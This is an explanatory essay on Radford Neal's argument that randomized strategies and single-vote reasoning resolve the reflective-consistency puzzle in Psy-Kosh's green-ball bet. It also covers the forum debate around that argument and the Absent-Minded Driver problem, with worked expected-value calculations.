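# Radford Neal on randomized decisions, reflective consistency and the Absent-Minded Driver

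## The green-ball bet and the charge of inconsistency

Decision theory is the study of how a rational person should choose when the outcome is uncertain. In the standard Bayesian version, a person holds beliefs as probabilities, revises them by a fixed rule as evidence comes in, and picks the act with the highest expected value. Expected value is the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a ticket with an even chance of paying $10 or nothing has an expected value of $5.

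Since 2009, contributors to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision-making, have argued over a betting puzzle that seems to break this theory. The people in the puzzle agree on the best plan beforehand, but after seeing evidence they fully expected, they seem to have good reason to do the opposite. If they do, the theory lacks reflective consistency, which means that when it is time to act, people still want to follow the plan they judged best beforehand.

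Radford Neal is an emeritus professor of statistics at the University of Toronto. He is cross-appointed in computer science and has long been interested in Bayesian inference. In a December 2023 LessWrong post, *Reflective consistency, randomized decisions, and the dangers of unrealistic thought experiments*, he defended something close to the standard theory against two writers who he thought had given up on it too quickly.

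His one addition is the randomized strategy, a plan to take an action with a set probability. Game theorists routinely use such plans, but Bayesians have traditionally seen no need for them, since the expected value of a mixture of two acts lies between the values of the two and so can't exceed the higher one.

### The bet

A fair coin toss picks one of two urns. One urn holds 18 green balls and 2 red, the other 2 green and 18 red. Twenty people each draw a ball from the chosen urn and keep it, without showing it to anyone. Everyone with a green ball then decides, alone, whether to take a bet. If they all agree, the group wins $1 for each green ball and loses $3 for each red one. A single refusal cancels the bet. The twenty share the total equally, so no one can profit at another's expense. They can discuss strategy beforehand but can't communicate once the drawing starts.

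If the bet goes ahead with the 18-green urn, the group gains 18 − 6 = 12 dollars. With the other urn it loses 54 − 2 = 52 dollars. At the planning stage, before anyone has drawn, the urns are equally likely, so a plan on which every green-ball holder bets is worth

(1/2)(12) + (1/2)(−52) = −20 dollars.

Refusing is worth zero. The group should agree to refuse.

Now suppose one of the twenty looks down and sees a green ball. Bayes' rule tells her to multiply the starting probability of each urn by the chance that it would have given her green. For the 18-green urn that is (1/2)(18/20) = 9/20, and for the other (1/2)(2/20) = 1/20. The first is nine times the second, so the 18-green urn now has probability 9/10. If she puts that number into the same sum, betting comes out at

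(9/10)(12) + (1/10)(−52) = +5.6 dollars.

It is normal to change one's mind on new evidence. Someone who plans a picnic and stays home because it rains has not contradicted herself, because her plan was always to go if the weather held. But the group had already considered the plan "bet if you hold a green ball" and found that it loses an average of $20 a round, so someone who draws a green ball learns nothing that the plan hadn't already taken into account. Both urns contain green balls, so in every round at least two people will make the second calculation. If they all act on it, the bet always goes ahead and the group takes that average loss. The twenty could foresee this, and would happily pay, say, $10 beforehand to have someone lock in their refusals.

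Both sums are arithmetically correct, which is what makes the puzzle annoying. A reader commenting on *The Perspective-based Explanation to the Reflective Inconsistency Paradox* (2024), by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer dadadarren, suggested picturing a hundred rounds from one player's seat. Filling in the money for a group that always bets gives this:

| | Rounds where this player holds green | Rounds where this player holds red |
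|---|---|---|
| 18-green urn | 45 rounds at +$12 | 5 rounds at +$12 |
| 2-green urn | 5 rounds at −$52 | 45 rounds at −$52 |
| Total | +$280 | −$2,280 |

The left column averages +$5.60 a round, which matches the green-ball holder's figure. The two columns together lose $2,000 over a hundred rounds, or $20 a round, which matches the planners' figure. Every player's left column looks good even though the group loses, because a round with 18 green balls appears in 18 players' left columns and a round with 2 green balls appears in only 2. The left columns therefore count the good rounds nine times as often as the bad ones. This explains why the two figures differ, but it doesn't yet settle what a person holding a green ball should do.

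### From copied people to marbles

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, posed the original, much stranger version of the puzzle in 2009. It used copies of a single person instead of twenty players, and a binary digit of pi, unknown to everyone involved, instead of a coin. If the digit has one value, 18 copies of you wake in green rooms and 2 in red rooms; if it has the other, the numbers swap. The experimenter asks every copy in a green room whether to pay $1 to each copy in a green room and steal $3 from each copy in a red one, and does so only if they all say yes. You wake in a green room. The sums are the same as before, −20 and +5.6.

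Anthropic evidence is the evidence people get from finding that they exist, or that they are in one place or situation rather than another. Yudkowsky argued that an agent that updated on such evidence would want to rewrite itself so that it no longer did. A reader called Psy-Kosh then pointed out in the comments that the clash doesn't depend on the copies. It also appears when people draw marbles from two buckets under the same betting rule.

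This made the problem much worse. Ape in the coat (2023) argued in *Anthropical Paradoxes are Paradoxes of Probability Theory* that if the clash was a good enough reason to stop updating on the colour of one's room, it must be an equally good reason to stop updating on the colour of a marble. Many people could give up anthropic reasoning without much regret, but it would be harder to give up learning about a bucket's contents from what is drawn out of it. Neal uses a version of Psy-Kosh's puzzle with balls and a randomly chosen urn, and treats the anthropic details as irrelevant.

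Yudkowsky's solution, in the words Neal quotes, is for agents to act "as if controlling all similar decision processes, including all copies of themselves". Causal decision theory instead says to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this view with two players who know they are psychological twins. If one cooperates, that is excellent evidence that the other will too, but it does not cause the other to cooperate, so a causal decision theorist does not count that evidence as a reason to cooperate. In the green-ball bet, such a theorist would count only what her own vote changes, while Yudkowsky's agent counts the votes of everyone who reasons as she does.

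That idea alone doesn't help, though. An agent who treats her vote as settling everybody's, and who also believes the 18-green urn has probability 9/10, repeats the calculation that caused the trouble, gets +5.6 and says yes. Updateless decision theory, invented by the researcher Wei Dai, restores the agreement by taking a further step. As LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains it, the best agent is the one whose whole policy, from possible observations to actions, looks best by the beliefs it started with. By those beliefs "refuse if green" is worth zero and "bet if green" is worth −20, and seeing a ball doesn't change that ranking. The theory therefore requires a person holding a green ball to vote as if the ball had taught her nothing, which Neal thinks is unnecessary.

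### Nine-tenths or one-half

Ape in the coat tried to get the same result from probability theory alone, by distinguishing the event "this person sees green" from the event "any person sees green". The first is nine times as likely with the 18-green urn as with the other, so learning it raises the probability of the 18-green urn to 9/10. The second is certain with either urn, so learning it leaves the probability at 1/2. On this account, the group bet does not depend on which individuals hold green balls, because some people always will, and they will always decide. A green-ball holder should therefore use 1/2, which makes the bet worth −20, and refuse it. If someone also offered her a private bet on which urn it was, she should use 9/10 and accept.

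Neal said that this lets one person hold two probabilities for the same event at the same time, and that it abandons standard probability theory. Ape in the coat replied in the comments on Neal's post that these were two different events and that the axioms allow them to have different probabilities.

Neal defended the figure 9/10 bluntly, writing "Really. It is." He added that denying it was like saying that electrical engineers don't understand how resistors work. Another reader fairly objected to argument by authority and repetition, though Neal had also given the calculation, which is sound. In his view, only the decision is controversial, not the beliefs. The holder starts at 1/2, learns something, and moves to 9/10.

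Neal also accepted that the green-ball holder should believe it would be good if everyone with a green ball took the bet. If she could cheat and force them all to take it, then (moral qualms aside) she should, for an expected gain of $5.60. This is counterintuitive but correct as long as she is the only one with that power. A single cheat who forces the bet whenever she draws green earns the group the $280 in the left-hand column above, or $2.80 a round. If all twenty had the power and used it, the bet would go ahead every time and the group would be back to an expected loss of $20 a round.

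Ape in the coat thought Neal missed the point by explaining why people would not change their actions, when the puzzle was which probability to use in the expected value, 50% or 90%, and what in probability theory justifies the choice.

Neal and Ape in the coat hardly differ on the numbers. Commenting on dadadarren's post the following month, Ape in the coat gave 9/10 as the probability of the 18-green urn given that "I" see green, which is Neal's figure, and Neal would surely accept that the probability given only that somebody sees green is 1/2. Both think a group that has agreed to refuse should go on refusing. Their disagreement about "the same event" is mostly a confusion over wording. Both formulas give the probability that the coin picked the 18-green urn, but they take different information into account. No one has to give up any claim to accept that an event can have different probabilities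 on different information.

A real disagreement remains about which facts the green-ball holder should use when she votes. She knows that somebody has a green ball and that she has one herself. The second fact implies the first, and Bayesian practice is to use everything one knows, but Ape in the coat has her set the second fact aside. A comment under dadadarren's post, apparently Neal's, shows why her own draw is news. In its example, an outsider can overrule the players and wants them to do well. He asks whether a green ball went to the barefoot, blonde participant with a bruised right thumb and several other listed features, a description he knows fits exactly one of the twenty participants. If the answer is yes, he should make the group take the bet, because learning that this particular person has a green ball gives him evidence about the urn.

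The example works only because he chose the description before he knew anything about the balls. If someone had first found a green-ball holder and then described that person to him, he would have learned nothing from the description, and 1/2 would be right. Each player is in the first situation, because who she is was fixed before she drew, and she could have drawn red. So Neal has the stronger argument about belief.

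dadadarren, who thinks 9/10 right for a player's own choices and 1/2 right for a plan that binds everyone, pressed Ape in the coat on a different case. Suppose you draw green and learn that all the others have said yes. Ape in the coat replied that you are then the only decider, so that 9/10 applies and you should say yes too. But the others' votes count toward the result just as they did before, and dadadarren could not see what had changed, except that 1/2 would now give the wrong answer. Ape in the coat compared the practice to calling the sky blue by day and black by night after checking which it is. That is a fair defence if there is a way of checking, and there more or less is: use 1/2 when the choice fixes what everyone does, and 9/10 when it fixes only one vote. A rule of that sort is about what a person's choice controls, which makes it a piece of decision theory, and the decision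 is where Neal said the difficulty lay. He keeps 9/10 throughout and finds the mistake elsewhere in the +5.6, in the assumption that one person's yes is enough to make the bet happen.

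## Neal's solution: one vote, and when randomizing pays

The +5.6 figure depends on every green-ball holder betting, but a single holder can block the bet and can't make it happen alone. In *Reflective consistency, randomized decisions, and the dangers of unrealistic thought experiments*, Neal instead uses the value of a holder's own vote, which is all she controls.

That value depends on what she expects the others to do. Suppose each of them agrees with probability p, independently of the rest. With the 18-green urn there are 17 other holders, who all agree with probability p¹⁷, and the group then gains $12. With the 2-green urn there is one other holder, who agrees with probability p, and the group then loses $52. She gives the 18-green urn a probability of 9/10, so the expected value of agreeing, in dollars for the whole group, is

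E(p) = (9/10)(12)p¹⁷ − (1/10)(52)p.

Refusing is worth zero. The middle column below gives E(p) for several values of p. The right-hand column gives the average result per round, judged at the planning stage, if all the holders adopt that p as their rule.

| Chance that each holder agrees (p) | Value of one holder's yes, E(p) | Value of the whole plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.5 | −$2.60 | −$6.50 |
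| 0.8 | −$3.92 | −$16.53 |
| 0.9 | −$2.88 | −$20.16 |
| 0.9553 | $0 | −$21.09 |
| 0.99 | +$3.96 | −$20.48 |
| 1 | +$5.60 | −$20.00 |

Ape in the coat confused the two columns. He saw that Neal's graph of E(p) was highest at p = 1 and asked whether people should therefore always bet, or whether a group with unsynchronized random number generators could do better than refusing by agreeing 90% or 99% of the time. The right-hand column shows that it couldn't. The graph gives the value of one person's yes when the others' habits are already fixed, so a high value doesn't mean those habits are a good plan for the group.

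E(p) is negative over most of its range because it is much easier to get one other person to agree than 17. If p is 1/2, the single other holder in the 2-green case agrees half the time, while the 17 others in the 18-green case all agree only once in 131,072 times. So she should refuse even though she is 90% sure that the urn is the good one, because if her vote turns out to be decisive, the odds are more than 7,000 to one that it is the bad one.

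Now suppose the twenty have agreed to refuse, and she expects the others to keep their word. Then p and E(p) are both zero. Her yes would change nothing, so the two choices are tied and she has no reason to break the agreement. But Neal points out that in reality there must be some small chance of a holder breaking it, and a small independent chance makes refusing the better choice. At p = 0.01, saying yes would cost the group about five cents on average. The 17 others are reliable enough to make saying yes worthwhile only when p is above 0.9553.

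Above that point Neal says she should agree, and one reader of his post wouldn't accept this. The reader imagined that the players were betting on behalf of a charity. The charity sees money going out whenever the players coordinate on yes, so surely a green-ball holder should vote no even if she thinks everyone else will vote yes. Neal answered by counting the cases. If the other nineteen always agree and she always refuses, her refusal works only when she has a green ball. The bet still goes ahead when she draws red, which happens with the 18-green urn in 1/20 of all rounds and with the 2-green urn in 9/20. The charity's average result is

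(1/20)(12) + (9/20)(−52) = −22.8 dollars.

If she always agrees as well, the expected payoff is −20. Her refusals mostly cancel good bets, because she is nine times as likely to hold a green ball when the bet is good, and they leave most of the bad bets in place. The reader conceded the point. Refusing every time would be worth zero if everyone did it, but one person can't bring that about when the other nineteen are determined to bet.

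### The reversed bet

Randomizing doesn't help in the original bet, since no value of p above zero does better than refusing. To show when it does help, Neal swaps all the wins and losses. The group now loses $1 for each green ball and wins $3 for each red one, so it loses $12 with the 18-green urn and wins $52 with the 2-green urn. If every green-ball holder bets, the group makes an average of $20 a round.

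It seems that they should agree to do that. But a holder who expects all the others to bet will assign probability 9/10 to the urn that loses $12, which makes the expected value of agreeing −$5.60 for her. This reverses the original puzzle and is harder to dismiss, because she is now tempted to refuse, and she can bring about a refusal alone. If every holder refused for the same reason, the group would get nothing instead of $20.

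Neal's answer is that always betting wasn't the best plan to begin with. If each holder agrees with probability p, the plan is worth

R(p) = (1/2)(52)p² − (1/2)(12)p¹⁸ = 26p² − 6p¹⁸ dollars.

This is highest at p = 0.9553, where it comes to $21.09. Each holder refuses a little less than one time in twenty. Somebody refuses in about 56% of rounds when there are 18 holders, but in only about 9% when there are 2. Over a hundred rounds the group avoids about $336 of losses and gives up about $227 of winnings. Randomizing helps because a bet that needs everyone's consent is more likely to be refused when more people hold green balls, even though nobody knows how many do.

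A holder who expects the others to follow this plan can work out the value of her own yes as before. Since the payoffs have changed sign, the value has too:

F(p) = −E(p) = (1/10)(52)p − (9/10)(12)p¹⁷.

At p = 0.9553 it is zero, so she does equally well whether she agrees or refuses and has no incentive to depart from the plan.

Neal notes that the best p for the group is also the p that leaves a holder indifferent, but he doesn't derive the match. It isn't a coincidence. Suppose the group raises p by a tiny amount. Each of the twenty has an even chance of a green ball, so there are ten green-ball holders on average, and each of them now agrees slightly more often. Each one's extra agreement is worth F(p) for every unit of probability added, so the value of the plan changes ten times as fast. In symbols, the slope of R is

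R′(p) = 52p − 108p¹⁷ = 10F(p).

A plan is symmetric if every decision-maker follows the same rule. If F(p) were positive at the chosen p, the group could do better by raising p, and if it were negative, by lowering it. So if a best symmetric plan has p strictly between 0 and 1, F(p) must be zero there, which leaves each holder indifferent. Indifference doesn't guarantee that a plan is best, because F(p) is also zero at p = 0, where everyone refuses and the group earns nothing, the worst it could do here without betting at a loss.

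The restriction to symmetric plans turns out to matter a lot. Suppose the twenty choose one person by name before the draw, say Alice, who will always refuse if she gets a green ball, while everyone else always agrees. With the 18-green urn Alice holds green nine times in ten, so the $12 loss goes through only one time in ten. With the 2-green urn she holds green one time in ten, so the $52 win goes through nine times in ten. The plan is worth

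(1/2)(0.9)(52) − (1/2)(0.1)(12) = 22.8 dollars,

which is more than the $21.09 from randomizing, and nobody has to spin a wheel.

The holders also have better reasons to keep to it. If Alice draws green and expects everyone else to agree, her yes is worth −$5.60, so she wants to refuse. Anyone else with a green ball knows that the bet will go ahead only if Alice has a red one. Alice would hold red with probability 2/19 in the 18-green case and 18/19 in the 2-green case, so a yes is worth

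(1/10)(18/19)(52) − (9/10)(2/19)(12) ≈ 3.79 dollars,

and this holder wants to agree. Nobody is indifferent.

No randomized plan can beat the best plan with assigned roles. If nineteen people's rules are held fixed, the group's average result changes linearly with how often the twentieth agrees, so either "always" or "never" does at least as well as anything in between. Replacing each person's rule this way, one at a time, turns any randomized plan into a non-randomized plan that is at least as good. The old Bayesian opinion that randomizing is unnecessary is therefore right for a group that can assign roles, and Neal's twenty people can, because his rules let them discuss strategy beforehand. He also insisted in the comments that all real people have characteristics that uniquely identify them. His figure of 0.9553 is the best value of p for people who must all follow the same rule, a restriction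 that fits players who can't tell themselves apart better than it fits the people he had in mind.

### Independence, penalties and a single yes

Ape in the coat mainly complained that Neal had solved a different, more convenient problem. He said the original problem didn't assume that people act independently, and that it gave the players plenty of time to agree on a coordinated solution. Neal replied that the whole point was whether people would change their minds after drawing a green ball, despite having coordinated, and that there is no puzzle if they aren't allowed to.

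That reply is fair, but Neal's argument depends more on independence than he acknowledges. Suppose a holder thinks the others will almost certainly refuse, but that there is a 1% chance that the same argument has won them all over and they will agree together. Her vote would then be decisive whichever urn it is, so her yes is worth 1% of $5.60, or about +5.6 cents. If instead each of the others has a separate 1% chance of agreeing, her yes is worth about −5.2 cents. The same small doubt about the agreement can therefore favor either vote, depending on whether she thinks the others would lapse together or separately. A joint lapse is plausible when twenty people have sat in a room and heard the case for +$5.60. Neal's claim that refusing is the right decision over "a wide range of beliefs" about the others holds for beliefs in which they lapse separately. If she is sure they will all refuse,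 independence doesn't matter, and her two options tie again.

The complaint also covered a rule that Yudkowsky had mentioned in passing, under which everyone loses $50 if the holders give conflicting answers. Yudkowsky offered it as a way to help causal decision theorists coordinate. Neal didn't regard it as part of the basic problem, but said it strengthened the reason to refuse when the others were likely to refuse. Both urns contain at least two green balls, so someone who says yes when all the others say no always triggers the penalty, which turns the tie at p = 0 into a clear preference for refusing.

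In the reversed bet, though, the penalty ruins the randomized plan, as Ape in the coat said it would. At p = 0.9553, the holders give conflicting answers in about 32% of rounds. Even if the $50 were a single fine on the whole group, it would cost about $16 a round, and the twenty would do better to bet every time and take their $20. Neal introduced the reversed bet to argue that forcing people to answer alike doesn't help, because it can rule out a better plan. Ape in the coat is right that the penalty makes it a different game, but Neal can accept this and keep his argument, because the best plan can depend on the rules.

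A more serious challenge to Neal's solution was the suggestion that the bet go ahead if only one green-ball holder agrees. Ape in the coat thought this simple change "immediately invalidates your clever probabilistic solution". It removes the veto that Neal's first argument relies on. A holder who expects all the others to refuse can now make the bet happen alone, so +5.6 is the correct figure for her and gives her a reason to break an agreement to refuse. If every holder breaks it, the group loses $20 a round.

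Jessica Taylor, who had proved a general theorem about plans and single decisions in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*, gave the answer. (UDT is updateless decision theory, CDT is causal decision theory, and SIA is a rule for assigning self-locating probabilities, which are probabilities about where or when one is.) She wrote that each holder should say yes a small percentage of the time, because 18 people have many more chances to produce a single yes than 2 people do. In her example, each holder says yes 1% of the time, so at least one person says yes in about 17% of rounds with the 18-green urn and 2% with the other. This earns the group about 48 cents a round.

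The best rate is about 4.5%, which earns about $1.09. The one-yes game is equivalent to the reversed bet. If q is the chance that a holder says no, the plan is worth R(q) − 20, so the best q is 0.9553 and the gain is the same $1.09 by which randomizing beat always betting. A holder is again indifferent when the others follow the best plan, as Taylor expected. Assigning roles is better here too, since the group would earn $2.80 if one named person always said yes and the others always said no. Ape in the coat accepted her answer at once ("Shame on me"), though he kept his main objection.

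So the variant does defeat the veto argument, but randomizing solves the problem. Neal needs the veto argument for games in which a single person can only block the bet, and randomizing for games in which a single person can be tempted to choose differently from the plan.

### Ties and bad agreements

At the best p in the reversed bet, ordinary Bayesian theory leaves a holder indifferent between agreeing and refusing, so she may follow the plan, but she may equally agree every time or refuse every time. Neal called it "somewhat disappointing" that the theory doesn't recommend the plan, and thought some elaboration of it would be useful where randomizing helps. If all the holders agreed every time, the group would make $20 instead of $21.09, and if they all refused every time, it would make nothing. In either case, none of them would have made a mistake by the theory's standards, as long as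 each expected the others to randomize as planned.

In *The Perspective-based Explanation to the Reflective Inconsistency Paradox*, dadadarren argues that a coordination plan and a personal decision needn't agree, because the plan prescribes what everyone does while the decision takes other people's behaviour as given. On this view, someone who departs from the plan after drawing a ball has stopped coordinating and is deciding only for herself, which is no reason for disappointment. To illustrate this, dadadarren suggests a version in which only people with red balls share the winnings and losses. A green-ball holder's vote then doesn't affect how much money she herself gains or loses, though the group would still want her to refuse in the original bet.

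The distinction is sound, but "thinking for herself" is a strange description of a game in which the twenty share everything equally. The red-ball version introduces a conflict of interest that the original doesn't have. In Neal's game, the planner and the holder differ only in how much each can change, and it would be reasonable to want a theory under which people with identical interests carry out the plan they all prefer.

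A later comment on Neal's post, apparently also by dadadarren, raises a more serious difficulty. The commenter agrees that the calculation should include other people's choices as facts about the world, but questions how safe it is to assume that they will stick to the plan. If they depart from it, the holder should too. In the reversed bet, a holder who thinks the others agree 90% of the time should always agree, for an expected gain of $2.88, while one who thinks they agree 99% of the time should always refuse, since agreeing has an expected cost of $3.96.

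The consequences are worse in the original green-ball bet. Suppose everyone expects everyone else to bet. Each holder calculates E(1) = +5.6 and agrees. Their expectations are correct, and no one could have improved matters by refusing alone, yet the group loses an average of $20 a round. dadadarren describes this outcome in a footnote and denies that it is inconsistent, since the players would still prefer the coordinated plan and have merely stopped following it. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by being the only one to change. It is also a Nash equilibrium for everyone to refuse. But a holder who expects everyone to refuse is indifferent, while one who expects everyone to bet calculates a gain of $5.60 from joining in, so each person has a stronger incentive to stick to the losing equilibrium.

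Neal's calculation for a single vote requires a value of p, so it can't settle the choice between the two. That choice has to be made at the planning stage, where the twenty compare zero with −20 and agree to refuse. Because they have just talked it over, their agreement gives each of them fairly good evidence about what the others will do, and Neal is right that it would take something unusual to make a holder think the others were 99% likely to bet. Twenty strangers who never talked might also guess that the rest would refuse, since refusing is plainly better for everyone, but they would be relying on that guess, and a 9/10 belief about the urn wouldn't help them check it.

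## The Absent-Minded Driver: one forgetful person, two identical choices

Twenty people drawing balls can avoid randomizing by giving one of them, such as Alice, a different rule from the rest. This is impossible in the Absent-Minded Driver problem, because the decision-makers are one person at two moments he can't tell apart. Neal's post doesn't discuss the problem, but his approach to the green-ball bet also applies here. Neal evaluates one person's choice by taking the other choices as given, and he allows randomized strategies, both of which the driver needs.

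The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the driver, with the payoffs used here, in a 1997 paper on decisions made by people who forget earlier choices or observations (imperfect recall). In *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), the game theorists Aumann, Hart and Perry called the example "provocative and worth having" but denied that it was a paradox.

The driver must leave the highway at the second of two intersections to get home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads somewhere dreadful, worth 0, and if he continues past both he ends up at a motel, worth 1. The intersections look identical, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. He knows all this before he sets out.

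If he continues with probability p at each intersection, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². The plan is worth

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3. Without randomizing, the best he can do is continue every time and get 1.

### Second thoughts on the road

Suppose the driver sets out planning to continue through each intersection with probability p = 2/3, and comes to an intersection. Over 900 trips he would reach 900 first intersections and 600 second ones, so he gives probability 3/5 to being at the first. In general, this probability is 1/(1 + p).

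He might now treat his decision as settling what he does at both intersections. If a is the probability that he is at the first, a new value of p is worth

a(4p − 3p²) + (1 − a)(4 − 3p),

because at the second intersection he has already avoided the dreadful exit. With a fixed at 3/5, the best p is 1/3, as Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, points out. Switching appears to raise his expected payoff from 8/5 to 9/5.

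But if he continues with probability 1/3 at each intersection, he reaches the second one less often, and a should be 3/4. The best p is then 1/2, which changes a again. The corrections settle at p = 4/9, where a is 9/13 and the best p is again 4/9. *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein's reply to their critics, gives this as the only consistent answer for a driver who assumes that he will follow his new strategy now and at any later intersection.

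He could instead let a change along with p while comparing his options. Putting 1/(1 + p) in place of a turns the expression into

(8p − 6p²)/(1 + p),

which is highest at p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. The table compares these answers. Its last column anticipates the reply that Aumann and his co-authors gave.

| Chance of continuing (p) | Average payoff per trip | Average payoff per intersection reached | Gain from continuing this once instead of exiting |
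|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.000 | 1.500 | +1.500 |
| 4/9 | 1.185 | 1.641 | +0.923 |
| 0.53 | 1.275 | 1.670 | +0.547 |
| 2/3 | 1.333 | 1.600 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 |

The answer 0.53 does best only in the third column, which counts a trip's payoff once for each intersection the driver reaches, so trips that end at the first exit count once and all others count twice. A driver who makes the trip once and gets one payoff should care about the second column.

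The third column would be right for a game that a reader called JBlack described in a comment on dadadarren's post *Absent-Minded Driver and Self-Locating Probabilities* (2021). Several selfish drivers each make the decision at one intersection, without knowing which, and every one of them receives the full payoff. In JBlack's example, a road has 1,000 intersections. The first exit pays $100, the second pays nothing, and every later exit pays $101. A lone forgetful driver does better by always exiting, which earns $100, than by exiting with 2% probability at each intersection, which earns $99.00 on average. The selfish drivers do better with the 2% rule, which earns each of them $100.92 on average, because most of them are at intersections beyond the second exit.

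A defender of 0.53 can say that the driver learns something on the road. By the time he could have reached the second intersection, he might instead have been on the dreadful road, and seeing an intersection rules that out. At p = 2/3, this raises the probability that his trip passes both intersections from 2/3 at home to 4/5 at an intersection. The belief is reasonable, but he could have predicted it before leaving, and a policy of acting on it by switching to 0.53 lowers his average payoff by about 0.06 per trip. Anyone who accepts 0.53 has to say that the driver should regret having bound himself to the plan that earns the most.

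### Controlling one intersection

Aumann, Hart and Perry argue that the driver is mistaken about what he controls. Piccione and Rubinstein quote them as saying that at one intersection he "can determine the action only there, and not at the other intersection". He knows that the same reasoning will lead him to the same choice at both, but he should still take his behaviour at the other one as given. A choice that is best under these conditions is called action-optimal.

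Suppose he expects to continue with probability p at the other intersection. If he is at the first, continuing is worth 4 − 3p and exiting is worth 0. If he is at the second, continuing is worth 1 and exiting 4. Weighted by the probabilities of being at each, continuing gains him

[(4 − 3p) − 3p]/(1 + p) = (4 − 6p)/(1 + p).

This gain is zero at p = 2/3, so a driver who follows the original plan has no reason to abandon it. A driver who expects to use 4/9 or 0.53 does, because he would do better to continue for certain. A driver at p = 2/3 is indifferent for the same reason the holder is indifferent in the reversed bet. The driver meets an average of 1 + p intersections per trip, and multiplying the gain by that number gives 4 − 6p, the slope of V(p).

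It also has the same weakness. If the driver is sure that he uses 2/3, exiting and continuing are both worth 8/5, and Schwarz asks how the driver can then be sure that he uses 2/3. The driver can appeal to the plan he made at home, as Neal's ball-drawers could appeal to their agreement, provided he forgets only intersections and not the plan.

That 8/5 is odd because the same plan was worth 4/3 at home, and the driver was certain to reach an intersection. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) explain the change with a passenger who has no control over the car. The car exits with probability 1/2 at each intersection, so at the start the passenger puts the probability that it passes both at 1/4, but at an intersection he puts it at 1/3. A $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both has an expected loss of $5 at the start and an expected gain of $3.33 at an intersection.

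The passenger is right to refuse the ticket at the start and to buy it on the road. If he buys one at every intersection, he gets one losing ticket half the time, two losing tickets a quarter of the time and two winning tickets a quarter of the time, for an average profit of $5 a trip. He has more tickets on the trips where they are more likely to win. His probability can therefore change predictably without making him inconsistent, because "buy at every intersection" was already the best plan for the road. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz reached a similar verdict about the driver by a different analysis in *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003). He concluded that the driver's valuation of his strategy does change, but that the driver is not really in danger of abandoning it.

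Piccione and Rubinstein accepted that it was plausible to assume the driver controls his choice at only one intersection, but saw no reason why this should be the only permissible assumption. Critics had called control over both intersections a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein applied the same phrase to the critics' assumption, asking why a driver should believe that his change of mind is a single event, with no bearing on what he will do in identical circumstances a few minutes later.

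They also devised a test in which a program in the car works out the rational strategy at each intersection and then asks the driver to type Y or N. Typing Y carries out the strategy, while typing N erases the program and installs another, which continues with a fixed probability at this intersection and any later one. A driver who trusts the program should surely type Y. But if it recommends continuing with probability 2/3 and the replacement uses 1/3, typing N is worth 9/5 and typing Y is worth 8/5, as in the earlier calculation, and this time he does control both intersections.

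The test is ingenious, but it changes the problem. A driver who types N at the first intersection never sees the question at the second, so the erased program acts as a kind of memory, which he should have planned to use. If he types N a quarter of the time, his average payoff rises from 1.333 to 1.375, and at that rate he is indifferent between the two keys whenever the question appears. Typing Y every time was not the best plan, so the test doesn't show a conflict between the best plan and the best action.

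### When a worse plan looks better

The best plan and the single decision also match in other problems where the agent sees only its current situation and remembers nothing before it, as Jessica Taylor proved in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*. A policy passes her test if every action it sometimes takes has the highest expected value, with the rest of the policy held fixed and each possible location weighted by how often the agent visits it. Every optimal policy passes, because otherwise shifting a little probability toward a better action would improve the whole plan.

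The theorem disproves the claim in Schwarz's draft that Aumann's approach has no solution if the first exit also leads to a motel worth 1. In that case p = 1/2 is the best plan, and it passes the test. But the theorem requires the driver's decision points to fall into separate groups, with the points inside each group indistinguishable. Board relaxes this condition in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* and constructs a case in which the best plan isn't action-optimal.

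A policy can also pass the test without being the best plan. Aumann and his co-authors gave an example with three identical intersections, where the exits pay 7, 0 and 22 in order and continuing past all three pays 2. The plan is worth

7(1 − p) + 22p²(1 − p) + 2p³ = 7 − 7p + 22p² − 20p³.

The driver should always exit at once (p = 0), for a payoff of 7. But p = 0, p = 7/30 and p = 1/2 all pass the test. The plan with p = 1/2 is worth only 6.5, and the plan with p = 7/30 is worth about 6.3, less than if p were slightly higher or lower.

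Once the driver is on the road, though, p = 1/2 looks better than exiting at once. A driver who uses p = 1/2 has a 4/7 chance of being at the first intersection, 2/7 of being at the second and 1/7 of being at the third. His expected payoffs there are 6.5, 6 and 12, which gives a weighted average of 50/7, or about 7.14. A driver who always exits knows that he is at the first intersection and expects 7. dadadarren asks why that driver shouldn't switch to p = 1/2.

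Aumann replies that a player can't choose an equilibrium from inside the game. The driver has to coordinate with himself, and because he is absent-minded he can do so only at the planning stage, where 7 is better than 6.5. dadadarren finds this ad hoc, since even separate people playing a coordination game might each pick the equilibrium with the highest payoff. He also objects that the self-locating probabilities don't affect the decision, because Aumann always chooses the best plan whatever payoff they give. He thinks "this is the first intersection" has no valid probability, so the 50/7 is meaningless.

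JBlack had a better answer. The figure of 50/7 is right only if the driver has been using p = 1/2 all along. A driver who planned to exit at once is certainly at the first intersection, and switching to p = 1/2 there would lower his expected payoff from 7 to 6.5.

This answer doesn't require giving up self-locating probabilities. Another reader simulated the original problem with p = 4/9, and the driver was at the first intersection for 9/13 of his decisions, which matches the formula. dadadarren is right that the driver can find the best plan without self-locating probabilities. But using them gives the correct prices for the passenger's tickets, and the driver needs them to check that he has no reason to change his plan once he is on the road.

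Schwarz still has the driver assign probabilities to the intersections, but by a different rule. At an intersection, the driver gives each complete trip the probability it had at home. With p = 2/3, the trip that ends at the first exit keeps its probability of 1/3, and the driver divides the other 2/3 equally between the two intersections. He is then at the first with probability 2/3 instead of 3/5. If he also assumes that he makes the same choice everywhere, the value of a strategy on the road is 4p − 3p², so he expects 4/3 there, as he did at home. But strangely, if someone tells this driver that he is at the first intersection, he must give probability 1/2 to continuing, although he knows that the device he is about to use continues two times in three.

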